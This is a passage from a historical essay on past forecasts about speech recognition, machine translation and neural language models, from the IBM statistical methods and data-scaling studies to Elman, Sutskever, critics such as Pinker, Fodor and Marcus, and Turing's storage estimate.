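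Pierce's premise nevertheless persisted after his letter. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Labs, still described transcription as "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message. Bill Benzon, who had summarised the reports from ARPA's project in the 1970s, expressed his surprise in a comment on Liberman's post: "It shouldn't have been possible to achieve those results with those methods."

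### The crude force of computers

In the mid-1980s Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer took walks after lunch and talked about where else their methods might work. They settled on translation and the stock market. (Mercer and another colleague, Peter Brown, left in 1993 for a hedge fund that became extremely successful.)

For translation they used the same formula with different letters. They treated each French sentence, F, as if the speaker had thought it in English, E, and it had come out in French. The program looks for the E that maximises P(F|E) × P(E). The first term favours English words that often correspond to the French ones, and the second favours fluent English. Canada's parliament publishes its proceedings in both languages, which gave the group a huge supply of matched sentences. None of them spoke French, so they enrolled in a two-week course.

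They sent their first results to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer wrote in March 1988 that Weaver had recognised the validity of a statistical approach by 1949, but that everyone knew it was mistaken by 1950. "The crude force of computers is not science," the reviewer added. The organisers still accepted the paper. In *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, Way thinks Makoto Nagao was probably one of those responsible. Nagao had proposed in 1984 that programs should translate by imitating stored examples. He told Way that he had doubted anyone could write a complete grammar, or know which rule to change when a translation went wrong.

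Brown presented the work at another translation conference the same year, and people who were there remember it differently. Pierre Isabelle recalls Brown saying that statistics was about to eradicate rule-based methods in translation, as it already had in speech, though he isn't certain it was on that occasion. He remembers people shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief. Harold Somers, who sat next to Brown on the panel, remembers a gentler tone, more like "you ain't gonna like this but…". Walter Daelemans recalls that researchers from Leuven laughed the method off as word-by-word translation, which he thinks was probably fair at the time.

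Brown denies making the remark about eradication. He told Way that it would have been antagonistic, which isn't his style, and that colleagues who were there agreed with him. If Isabelle is right, Brown made one of the boldest correct forecasts of the period. But a disputed memory is weaker evidence than a dated text, and the group wrote much more cautiously in its papers at the time.

### What the winners expected next

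In their 1988 papers, Brown and his colleagues wrote little about grammar, but said this might only reflect their uncertainty about how much they would need. They hoped that later statistical methods would use sentence structure. In 1990 they wrote that they hoped to build grammars of French and English and base future translation models on them.

Jelinek says the same about speech. The group was dissatisfied with n-gram models and "sure" that an appropriate grammatical approach would be better. In 1987 they paid Lancaster University to mark the grammatical structure of many sentences so that a program could learn a grammar from them. The group wanted quantity more than quality and believed that mistakes would cancel out, so they preferred intelligent native speakers to expert linguists. Local housewives did the work, led by a high-school drop-out.

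Grammar helped less than the group had hoped. Labeling the previous words as nouns, verbs and so on did not improve the language model. Some more elaborate models did improve the results, but the group didn't think the gain justified the added complexity. Jelinek thought it was even less justified once the Internet had supplied enormous amounts of text.

Brown later told Way that getting the mathematics straight came first, and that then "linguistic knowledge will be what matters". Way agreed. He thought the field had lost about ten years by not listening, and that translation systems based on syntax were finally arriving. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers often found that linguistic structure helped when they had little data, and that Google then tried the promising methods on its far larger collections. Google's statistical translation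 system was still a lookup table of phrases when it was retired.

The IBM group therefore claimed early that programs should learn language from examples rather than follow hand-built rules, and they made that claim about translation when almost everyone in the field thought it absurd. They valued large amounts of text, but they expected the next big improvement to come from grammar rather than scale, even if a program had to learn the grammar from examples. A colleague who trusted their record and followed their advice in 1990 would have spent years on the wrong approach.

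### A thousand times more text

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker and decided to try more text before looking for a cleverer learning method or better clues for it to use. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as *then* and *than* or *principal* and *principle*. They collected a billion words of text, while earlier work on this problem had used less than a million.

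Each program's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount every time the training text grew tenfold, and was still rising at a billion words. One standard method's accuracy on *among* and *between* rose from 82% at a million words to 90% at a billion. Its accuracy on *then* and *than* rose from 96.2% to 98.8%, which removed about two-thirds of the mistakes.

Banko and Brill show how easily someone could have missed this in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*. The curve for one program kept climbing when they made the million-word collection a thousand times larger. But when they first drew it, from 100,000 to a million words, it seemed to be levelling off, as any curve that needs ten times the text for each step eventually does on an evenly spaced axis. A reader who saw only that part would have concluded that more text was hardly worth collecting.

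The ranking of the programs changed too. The simplest one used only the words immediately before and after the gap. Trained on 10 million words, it beat all the more sophisticated programs trained on one million, which is a good argument for more text. At a billion words it was the worst, because the others gained more from the extra text. The choice of method still mattered, but researchers could not make it from experiments on a million words.

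They also examined a sample of the mistakes that one of their better programs still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the program had not seen some informative word in training, so more text might help. In 42%, the nearby words were not enough to determine the right answer, so more text would not help a program that looked only at those words. These figures give a fairly good picture of what remained to be done, which was to train on far more text and use more of the context.

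Choosing between *then* and *than* needs no human labelling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answer, but Banko and Brill thought few other problems had this advantage. When they had a committee of ten programs label additional training text, accuracy on *then* and *than* rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.9% as the committee's mistakes accumulated. So they recommended paying people to label much larger collections. They estimated that checking the parts of speech in a billion words would cost 15 million dollars, and hoped that better tools could make it far cheaper.

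Banko and Brill were right that the field needed far more text, but they expected people to label it. Their task, choosing between *then* and *than*, is a simple case of predicting a missing word, which is how the large networks of 2018 learned from unlabelled text.

The advantage of more sophisticated models also shrank somewhat as text collections grew. Joshua Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) combined the best known improvements to n-gram models and compared the result with a standard model. The improvements cut perplexity by as much as 50% with 100,000 words of training text, and still cut it by 41% with 284 million words.

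Saphra and colleagues describe a 2005 talk by Franz Och, who had helped invent the leading methods of statistical translation before joining Google. One of his slides showed translation quality rising with each increase in the amount of text, up to more than a trillion words. A co-author who attended remembers academics worrying about their grant applications and students wondering whether to leave the field. The next year, Google's translation team announced a trillion-word collection in a post reprinted by KDnuggets (2006), which repeated an old saying among speech researchers that "there's no data like more data".

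In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues described n-gram models, the largest of which was trained on 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion word sequences. To handle that many sequences, they used a very crude smoothing method, which they named Stupid Backoff, and found that its results approached those of the best method as the training text grew.

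The gains were real, but each one required more text than the last. Researchers usually score translation programs with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences their output shares with human translations. Saphra and colleagues point out that each equal gain in BLEU required doubling the text. Ten such gains therefore require about a thousand times as much text, and twenty require about a million times as much. In 2014, a five-word model built from 975 billion tokens of web text improved translations into several languages by 0.5 to 1.4 points on a scale of 100.

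In 2009 Norvig, Pereira and their Google colleague Alon Halevy argued in the essay "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They thought speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than other language tasks because people routinely transcribe and translate for their own purposes, which leaves plenty of examples for a program to learn from. They advised researchers to choose methods that can use unlabelled text, because there is so much more of it than labelled text.

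This comes closer to the scale claim than anything the IBM group wrote, and the advice about unlabelled text was better than Banko and Brill's. Halevy and his colleagues were right that data would matter, but they were wrong to recommend keeping its detail, as a giant table does, instead of summarising it in a model with a fixed set of parameters, which is what a neural network is.

### A flat line

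In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas*. He had looked at the US government's test results for conversational speech and found that accuracy stopped improving in 2001, at about 80%. People get up to 98% right, so the programs made ten times as many mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had checked again in 2006 and found no change. According to Fortner, more data and computing power made no difference, and the government had stopped the funding and the tests.

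Fortner argued that sound doesn't carry enough information for reliable recognition, even with statistics from a trillion words of text, and that a system would also need to understand what the words mean. Artificial intelligence would therefore have to come before good speech recognition. Pierce had made the same argument, but Fortner had forty years of measurements to support it. Fortner concluded that the approach of the previous two decades "has hit a dead end" and that people should also stop believing intelligent machines would arrive soon.

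Others read the situation differently. Liberman wrote the same year that speech recognition and translation were now "quite workable in many applications", without any major breakthrough. Jelinek had said in 2009 that the field was still so far from solving its problems that it could accept new students without worrying that they would need another field in mid-career. (Fourteen years later, Saphra and colleagues were writing for researchers whom ChatGPT had thrown into an "existential crisis".)

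While Fortner was declaring the field dead, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Toronto were trying deep neural networks on speech. They used the networks to estimate P(A|W), the probability of the sounds given the words, and left the rest of the system mostly unchanged. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that, on recorded telephone conversations, the standard method got 27.4% of the words wrong and a deep network trained on the same 309 hours of speech got 18.5% wrong. An older system had needed about 2,000 hours of recordings and some extra processing to do as well.

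In October 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of telephone conversations, the same as the professional transcribers it had tested. IBM tested more careful transcribers and put the human rate at 5.1%, which Microsoft's system matched in August 2017. These conversations were easier than some of those behind Fortner's 80%, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, machines had gone from far behind human transcribers to roughly level with them within seven years of his essay.

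These systems still looked for the words that maximise P(A|W) × P(W), but neural networks now largely estimated both probabilities. The systems also count against Pierce's view that speech recognition needed an intelligence like a native speaker's. Microsoft's 2017 system couldn't have taken part in a telephone call, but with good estimates of which words were likely, it could transcribe one about as well as a professional.

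Fortner was right that progress had stopped for the methods in use, and a forecast in 2001 of ten flat years would have been fairly accurate. But he mistook a limit of those methods for a limit of the whole approach of learning from recordings and text. He could not have distinguished the two from the plateau alone. He would have had to ask whether anyone had a different way of estimating the probabilities, and whether computers had become fast enough to try it. Banko and Brill's flat curve was different because their method was still improving and the graph stopped too soon.

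A rising curve can be just as misleading. Someone who extended the curve on Och's slide would have expected bigger phrase tables to keep producing the best translations, but neural translation abruptly replaced them. The size of an improvement is also an unreliable guide to its importance. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation scores by two or three points.

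### The pendulum

Kenneth Church expected a change of direction, and he had already been through one. As a student at MIT in the late 1970s, he was writing a grammar for speech recognition when Liberman suggested attaching probabilities to the rules. Church rejected the idea, quoting one of his professors, who used to say, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Ten years later he was among the first to bring statistics into research on text.

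Church published *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* in 2007 and again in 2011. He observed that the field had favoured data in the 1950s, theory in the 1970s and data again in the 1990s, and he tentatively listed "A Return to Rationalism?" for the 2010s. Two or three swings are a weak basis for extrapolation, and Church admitted that he had drawn the oscillation to make a point rather than fitting it to measurements. One reviewer noted that the pattern didn't hold for the 1930s.

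He also argued, more convincingly than with the pendulum, that his generation had made progress by choosing easy problems, the "low hanging fruit", such as patterns that span only two or three words. These problems would eventually run out, and the next generation would have to take up the difficulties that Chomsky, Minsky and Pierce had identified. He wanted students to learn about those difficulties, which textbooks had begun to omit.

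One of his examples comes from comments that AT&T telephone operators had collected, which readers then marked as good or bad for the company. *Mickey Mouse* was bad for AT&T if it described AT&T and good if it described a competitor. Many popular programs gave each word a fixed score and added up the scores, but no fixed score for *Mickey Mouse* can be right because its effect depends on which company it describes. Minsky and Papert had proved in 1969 that the simplest neural networks have the same limitation.

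Church was right that programs of this kind, and n-gram models, were running out of easy gains. A network with more layers can represent the insult correctly because it can respond to the combination of the expression and its target, and later networks could also connect words that were far apart. So the field had to deal with the old objections, and it did so with more learning and hardly any linguistic theory. Church mentioned the additional layers in a single sentence in 2011, before quoting Minsky and Papert's complaint that little had changed.

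Church reviewed his forecast ten years later. The next generation had rebelled, as he predicted, but Church and Liberman wrote that the rebellion "took an unexpected turn" and revived neural networks instead. Some colleagues told them that the field had been slow to accept these networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea. Church and Liberman think the shared tests helped, since people could accept a network because it made fewer mistakes, even if they had no theory of why it worked.

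## Forecasts from neural networks trained to predict text

A few researchers had been training neural networks to predict text since the late 1980s, long before test scores gave others a reason to. Their work came closest to the mechanism claim. Most of them made no forecast, and those who did had very little evidence that a network could hold a conversation.

### Twenty-nine words

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, described a network that reads one word at a time and predicts the next. Its 150 internal units receive each word along with a copy of their own activity from the previous step. Because that activity depended on earlier words, the network has a memory of no fixed length, though in practice it fades. Networks that feed their own activity back in this way are called recurrent.

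Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as *woman smash plate*, from 29 nouns and verbs. Each word reached the network as a row of 31 digits with a single 1 in a different position for each word, so the input for *dog* was no more like the input for *cat* than the input for *smash*. Over six passes through the text, training adjusted the network's connections according to how far each prediction was from the actual next word. The next word could not be predicted with certainty, but the network's outputs came close to the true probabilities.

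Elman then grouped the words by how similarly the internal units responded to them. The nouns separated from the verbs. Among the nouns, living things separated from objects and people from animals, while foods grouped together, as did breakable things. The network had formed these categories without being given them, because they help with prediction. For example, different words follow *eat* and *smash*.

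He also replaced *man* with an invented word, *zog*, and ran the network without further training. *Zog* took *man*'s place among the words for people. The network had learned nothing about *zog*, so it must have been relying on the surrounding words.

Elman called his results preliminary and did not predict that a bigger version would learn English. He did not think prediction was a language learner's main goal, and he expected a realistic model to need some contact with the world that words describe. He repeated a colleague's joke that the network's task was like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio, which is roughly how language models later learned.

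### Neighbouring sentences

Elman's sentences came from templates, and real text is much less tidy. A program trained on *The cat is walking in the bedroom* should also give *A dog was running in a room* a fairly high probability. An n-gram model can't do this, because the two sentences share no pair of adjacent words. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) built a network that can. It gives similar words similar lists of numbers, and a small change in those numbers changes the probability only slightly, so each training sentence also raises the probability of a great many sentences like it.

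For news reports from the Associated Press, the network looked up 100 numbers for each of the previous five words and passed these 500 numbers to 60 internal units. It then computed a score, y, for each of the 17,964 words in its vocabulary and turned the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + e^(y_2) + … + e^(y_17,964))

The model has 100 numbers for each word in its vocabulary, plus 561 more to compute that word's score. Together with the connections into the internal units, these make about 11.9 million parameters. Training took three weeks on 40 processors and made five passes through 14 million words of news.

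Averaging the network's predictions with those of a simple n-gram model gave a perplexity of 109 on new reports, against 117 for the best n-gram model, a reduction of 7%. On a smaller and more varied collection, with 800,000 words for training, the same method gave 252 against 312, a reduction of 19%. The network alone scored 276 there.

These two results do not establish that the advantage of neural networks disappears as the text grows, partly because the collections were different and partly because the network showed no sign of having finished learning from the larger one. On the smaller collection, the network improved when it was given four previous words instead of two, while the n-gram models barely did. This result was a better guide, because Shannon's guessing game had shown how much there was to gain from long contexts, and the network could start to use them.

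Bengio and colleagues wanted faster training, more capacity and text collections of hundreds of millions of words, and they suggested recurrent networks that could take in a whole paragraph. They also suggested adding information from dictionaries and grammars, so they were not relying on scale alone. *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* found that their design does much better than expected when scaled up on modern hardware, and that it beats a basic transformer when both are limited to a short context.

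### Why predicting text is the same task as compressing it

Other people arrived at next-word prediction through file compression. To see the connection, suppose a sender and a receiver have identical language models. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among all the possible first words, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. She keeps the stretch for the actual first word, divides it in the same way among the possible second words, and so on. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, she ends up with a stretch 1/256 long. She can send a point inside it using about eight binary digits. The receiver makes the same divisions, sees which stretches contain the point, and reads off the words.

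This method is called arithmetic coding. The length of the compressed file is almost exactly the total surprisal of the text, so a model that predicts better makes a smaller file. Conversely, a program that compresses a text to eight bits has in effect given it a probability of 1/256. Compression researchers report bits per character, which is perplexity on a logarithmic scale. A score of 1.6 bits per character means a per-character perplexity of about 3.

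In 1996 Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil published "Sequential Neural Text Compression", in which a neural network predicted the next character of short newspaper articles. Their method produced smaller files than the standard Unix compression programs but was about a thousand times slower. They presented the network as a promising tool for compressing data.

Matt Mahoney's 1999 paper "Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence" was much more ambitious. Suppose a program knows how probable any stretch of human dialogue is. Given a question, Q, it can then work out the probability of each possible answer, A:

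P(A|Q) = P(QA) / P(Q)

The model calculates the probability of an answer by dividing the probability of the question followed by that answer by the probability of the question alone. If its probabilities match those of human dialogue, its answers will too, and it will pass Turing's test. Language models today answer questions in a similar way.

The argument shows that perfect prediction would be enough, but not that a program gets steadily closer to conversation as its predictions improve. A program can save a lot of bits by learning to spell, and more by learning that *milk* often comes soon after *cow*. It has to follow what the text is about only after it has used up such regularities. Mahoney couldn't say how much prediction would have to improve to reach that point, or whether any learning method would reach it.

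In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered 50,000 euros in prizes for compressing a file of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. He reasoned, as Mahoney had, that a program needs to understand an encyclopedia to compress it very well. Between 2006 and 2017 the record fell 17%, from about 18.3 million bytes to about 15.3 million. The winning programs combined many small predictors that people had selected and tuned.

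Hutter's rules count the size of the decompression program, since otherwise someone could hide the whole file inside it, and require the program to run on an ordinary computer within a time limit. These rules excluded large language models, the method that worked, because the parameters of Llama 3.1 alone take up about 8,000 times as much space as the original file. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model with 70 billion parameters to compress a larger piece of Wikipedia to about 8% of its size, not counting the model, compared with 32% for the common program gzip. The model's result is about 0.7 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range for English, although the model had probably seen much of the text in training.

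### Brute force

Recurrent networks like Elman's were hard to train on long texts. Training works backwards from each mistake to the earlier steps that contributed to it, multiplying the correction by some factor at every step. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves less than a thirty-thousandth of the correction, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. Researchers proved versions of this in the early 1990s, and most of them gave up on recurrent networks.

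Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a new training method that coped with the problem. Ilya Sutskever and James Martens were students at the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught. Their network had 1,500 internal units and 4.9 million parameters and predicted one character at a time. Training it on about 100 million characters of Wikipedia took five days on eight graphics processors.

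They gave the network the words "The meaning of life is", and it continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", followed by a phrase about a good boy. This was the most intriguing result of fewer than ten attempts. The rest of the passage is mostly grammatical but makes no sense.

However, the network could do things that no n-gram model can, such as closing brackets that it had opened 30 characters earlier. The Toronto researchers also trained a network of the same design on machine-learning papers. When the starting text was *(ABC et al*, this second network wrote a year and closed the bracket, as in a citation. Without the opening bracket, it put brackets around the year. It had never seen an author called ABC, so it couldn't have been matching strings from its training text.

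The Wikipedia network scored 1.60 bits per character. This was better than the 1.66 of a leading statistical model of the same kind, but worse than the 1.51 of Mahoney's compression program, which also used knowledge of whole words. Training on ten times more text improved the network's score only to 1.55. Sutskever and colleagues took this to mean that a network of that size had already learned most of what it could from the smaller collection, so the next step was to make the network larger. They wrote that if they could train one with "millions of units and billions of connections", it was possible that "brute force alone would be sufficient to achieve an even higher standard of performance". They added that this would take considerably more computing power.

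This statement comes closer than any other pre-2015 statement discussed here to joining the scale claim to the mechanism claim. It came eight years before GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. But it is only one sentence near the end of a paper, it is hedged with the word "possible", and the higher standard it mentions could be just a better score at predicting characters. The paper also describes the idea that perfect compression requires intelligence as speculative.

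Hinton went further in his lecture notes *Recurrent neural networks* (Hinton, 2013), where he wrote that these networks improve faster than other methods as the dataset grows, which would make them "very hard to beat". He also defended working with characters by saying that any method powerful enough to "understand the world by reading the web" should easily learn which strings are words. He seems to have thought that such a method was possible. He wrote that the 2011 network had learned a lot of syntax and many weak associations, such as one between cabbage and vegetables. Transformers beat recurrent networks within a few years, but they also improved with more data.

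### "Success is guaranteed"

In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all at Google, trained a recurrent network to translate English into French. It had 384 million parameters and learned from 12 million pairs of sentences. Five such networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, against 33.3 for a phrase-based statistical system. Sutskever presented the work at a conference in Montreal that December, and concluded that if you have a large dataset and train a very big neural network, success is guaranteed.

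This is the boldest forecast in the group, but it is easy to read too much into it. *Success is the only possible outcome* (Sutskever, 2018), a set of slides that two Toronto lecturers adapted from Sutskever's, guarantees success if the *labelled* training set is large enough, and adds that learning without labels is "still very hard". The wording may be the lecturers', but it fits the translation work, where people had supplied a French sentence for every English one.

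The slides also give an argument for the guarantee. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, and people can recognise an object in a tenth of a second, so the brain must do it in no more than ten sequential steps. A big network with ten layers should therefore be able to do it too. This is a good reason to expect success at recognising a face, but it doesn't obviously apply to writing a letter, which takes a person much longer than a tenth of a second. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report of an earlier talk, states that Sutskever limited the claim to perception and admitted that the excitement rested on empirical evidence.

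Sutskever had seen apparent limits disappear. In a 2015 interview, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he recalled that in the early 2000s researchers widely believed that networks with ten layers could not be trained. They had tried and failed because they started from the wrong random connection strengths. If these are too small, the signal shrinks at every layer until the output no longer depends on the input, and training cannot improve the network. With larger starting values, the same simple training method worked. Sutskever said that no theory explained why. He later told an interviewer, in Beyer's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that his work with Martens had taught him that anyone who trains a very large network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed".

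To get from Sutskever's guarantee to a language model, someone had to notice that text needs no labels because the next word is the label. Hinton made this point in his 2013 notes, writing that predicting the next item "blurs the distinction" between learning with labels and learning without them. Both halves of the mechanism claim were therefore available in Toronto by 2014, though neither man seems to have combined them in a published forecast. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, which did combine them. In December 2024 he accepted an award for the translation paper and predicted that this way of training would reach a limit because the internet contains only so much data, as reported in Nukta's *Smarter AI will become more unpredictable, ChatGPT creator says* (2024).

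The figures below show how far anyone had to extrapolate. Elman's parameter count is worked out from the size of his network.

| System | Parameters | Training text | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman, 1990 | About 32,000 | 27,354 words | Sort 29 words into categories |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2003 | 11.9 million | 14 million words | Predict news slightly better than an n-gram model |
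| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | 4.9 million | About 100 million characters | Write grammatical nonsense |
| Google translation network, 2014 | 384 million | 12 million sentence pairs | Translate slightly better than a phrase table |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 405 billion | Over 15 trillion tokens | Converse, translate and write programs |

Hinton made his own public forecasts in November 2014, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He expected "really understanding text and videos" to be among the most exciting areas of the next five years, and he set a five-year deadline for a system that could tell the story of a YouTube video. In November 2019, the best systems could produce a short caption for a clip. Models that could retell a long video arrived around 2024. He also said that in a few years a chip in someone's ear would translate English like the Babel fish in *The Hitchhiker's Guide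 to the Galaxy*. Apple's earphones began translating live conversations in 2025, though a phone does most of the processing. Both forecasts were right about what would happen but too early by at least five years.

### Membled

Psychologists and philosophers had been arguing since the 1980s that networks of this kind could not explain language. They first criticized a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland described in 1986. It learned to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense from 420 examples, such as *walk* and *walked* or *sing* and *sang*. It had no rule for adding *-ed*, yet it got many new verbs right and, like children, went through a stage of producing errors like *goed*.

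Steven Pinker and Alan Prince answered in 1988 with "On Language and Connectionism", a paper of more than a hundred pages. They showed that the childlike stage appeared because Rumelhart and McClelland had trained the network on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then suddenly added 410 others, most of them regular. Children's vocabularies don't change like that. The network also made mistakes that no child makes, such as *membled* as the past tense of *mail*. It worked only from sound, so it couldn't give *break* and *brake* different past tenses. It could also have learned to form the past tense by reversing the verb's sounds, which no human language does.

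These objections rested on the claim that speakers apply rules. A speaker who hears a new verb can add *-ed* to it, however odd it sounds, because the rule applies to any verb. On this view, a network that works by similarity should struggle with a verb unlike any in its training data.

Most of these faults were specific to the 1986 network. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern recurrent network on about 4,000 English verbs, and it got nearly all of them right, along with most of the regular verbs it hadn't been trained on. The following year, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks still matched people's choices for invented verbs rather poorly, and that the results varied between training runs. Language models easily distinguish *break* from *brake* because they process the rest of the sentence.

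Pinker and Prince may still be right that a network doesn't do this by rule. In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested which nouns a language model would form from invented adjectives. It preferred *friquishness* for *friquish*, like *selfishness*, and *cormasivity* for *cormasive*, like *sensitivity*. Where English usage varies, a theory based on similarity to stored words predicted the model's choices much better than a theory based on rules. So the network succeeded using roughly the method that Pinker and Prince had thought inadequate.

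### John loves the girl

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument the same year, in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture". A tourist with a phrase book might know *John loves the girl* but not *the girl loves John*, but anyone who knows English and understands one will understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. They argued that a mind that builds thoughts out of parts, using rules that apply to the parts, will automatically be systematic. A network might be systematic too, but someone could just as easily build one that handles the first sentence and not the second. They argued that a network whose internal states have no parts could be systematic only by accident, and that one whose states do have parts is only a way of building the symbol system they already believed in.

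Elman offered a partial answer. His network's activity for *boy* differed slightly between the start and end of a sentence, and its activity for *girl* differed in a similar way. The network therefore represented both the word and its position without separate symbols for either. But the test used only 29 words and three-word sentences, which was too little to settle the question.

As a forecast about ordinary networks, the argument held up for thirty years. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught recurrent networks to follow commands such as *walk twice* and *jump*, then tested them on commands that combined *jump* with other words, such as *jump twice*. The networks were right about 1% of the time. Four years later, Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a large language model 14 worked examples and asked it to break each command into smaller ones first. It got over 99% right on the same family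 of commands.

In a 2025 paper, "Scaling can lead to compositional generalization", Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that standard networks learn to combine familiar parts in new ways if the network and the training set are large enough and the examples cover enough of the possible combinations. When the networks succeeded, the researchers could also identify the separate parts in the networks' internal activity. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that systematicity depends on what a network is trained on, but not the expectation many readers took from them, that training would never be enough. Futrell and Mahowald's 2026 test with the invented verb *glart* also suggests that training can be enough, because the model had to work out who was doing what to whom with a word it could not have learned beforehand.

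Some researchers dispute that the problem is solved. Tim Woydt and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks trained specially for this kind of task succeed only under narrow conditions, and that no network has yet learned to combine ideas as people do. Another result seems to fit Fodor's criticism. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mothers of various celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they named the mother and asked for her child, it was right 33% of the time. GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in the conversation, but often failed to reverse one it had to recall from training.

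### A blicket is a blicket

Gary Marcus, one of Pinker's former students, gave the most precise version of the case against these networks. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a network trained to copy binary numbers, all of them even and so ending in 0. A person shown a few of these examples will copy 1111 correctly, but the network gives 1110. Each output unit has its own connections, and the unit for the last digit was trained only to output 0, so it does that whatever the input.

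The same thing happens with words. A person who reads *a rose is a rose, a lily is a lily, a blicket is a* will say *blicket*. A network like Elman's can't, because training taught it to keep the output for *blicket* off. Elman didn't have this problem with *zog* because he used it only as an input. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, which can stand for anything, and operations that apply to them.

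He diagnosed the problem correctly, and two later changes addressed it. Language models build words from pieces that are common in the training text, so an unfamiliar word doesn't need an output that was never used in training. The 2011 network already had this advantage because it worked with characters. In Hinton's lecture notes, it adds an *s* to an invented verb after a name (*Sheila thrunges*) but usually not after a plural (*People thrunge*). Transformers can also copy from earlier passages. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found units in language models that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. This is quite similar to an operation on a variable, and the models learned it by predicting text.

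In a November 2012 *New Yorker* article about deep learning, Marcus wrote that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He argued that deep networks had no obvious way to represent causes or draw logical inferences, and he expected them to be one part of a larger system that also used other methods.

He considered his view confirmed in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models that reason at length before answering. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved it with a few discs but failed completely with more, even when the prompt included the procedure. However, ten discs require 1,023 moves, and critics pointed out that a model could fail by reaching its length limit or making a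 single mistake, even if it understood the puzzle. The same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

Marcus replies that a model that writes and runs programs is the kind of hybrid he had recommended. He is partly right, since the computer running the program manipulates symbols by rule. But he had expected people to design the symbolic part and join it to the network. Instead, the network learned to write programs from examples, mostly by predicting code that people had already written.

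### The eve of the change

Engineers took Michael Jordan's doubt about coupling "huge amounts of data with black-box learning architectures" more seriously than any of these objections, because he was a leading figure in machine learning and had worked on recurrent networks himself in the 1980s. He also thought that deep learning's results were weaker for language than for vision. Still, when asked what he would do with a billion dollars, he said he would spend it on a NASA-sized programme to work on language, which he saw as a source of "highly structured inference problems".

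In a 2015 essay, reprinted as Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017), Manning agreed with Jordan that the results for language were weaker. Most of the gains so far had come from representing words as lists of numbers, and few from deep networks themselves. Representing words this way made the ever-larger tables of n-gram models look "conceptually bankrupt". But Manning was "much less convinced" by the doubt about data and black-box learning, and pointed to neural translation as a sign of what deep networks could do.

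At a workshop that summer, Neil Lawrence had compared the field to a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning, "waiting to be flattened". Manning told his colleagues not to panic. He argued that the problems of language would not go away, and that people who understood language would design whatever solved them. His examples of this design work were a common scheme for marking the grammar of all languages, which was taking up much of his own time, and a notation for the meanings of sentences. He also hoped more people would study how a network could build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words.

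Manning was better placed to judge than almost anyone and more open to neural networks than most linguists, but he still expected progress to come through linguistic design. Three years later, the networks that changed the field learned from plain text with no grammar marked in it.

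## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

Hinton and Sutskever expected larger networks to do better, but neither worked out when computers would be fast enough to train one that could hold a conversation. Other forecasters estimated how much storage or computation a mind needs, then extended the trend in how much a given sum could buy to predict when that amount would be affordable. This method requires no theory of language, but it also doesn't indicate which program will work.

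### Turing's billion digits

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (Turing, 1950) described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to say which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers storing about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

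Turing's figure of a billion digits of storage was a guess. He knew of estimates of the brain's storage that ran from 10^10 to 10^15 digits, and he leaned towards the low end. He supposed that most of the brain's storage held visual impressions, so a billion digits should be enough to play the imitation game, at any rate "against a blind man". Engineers could already have built a store of ten million digits, so he was counting on a hundredfold increase.

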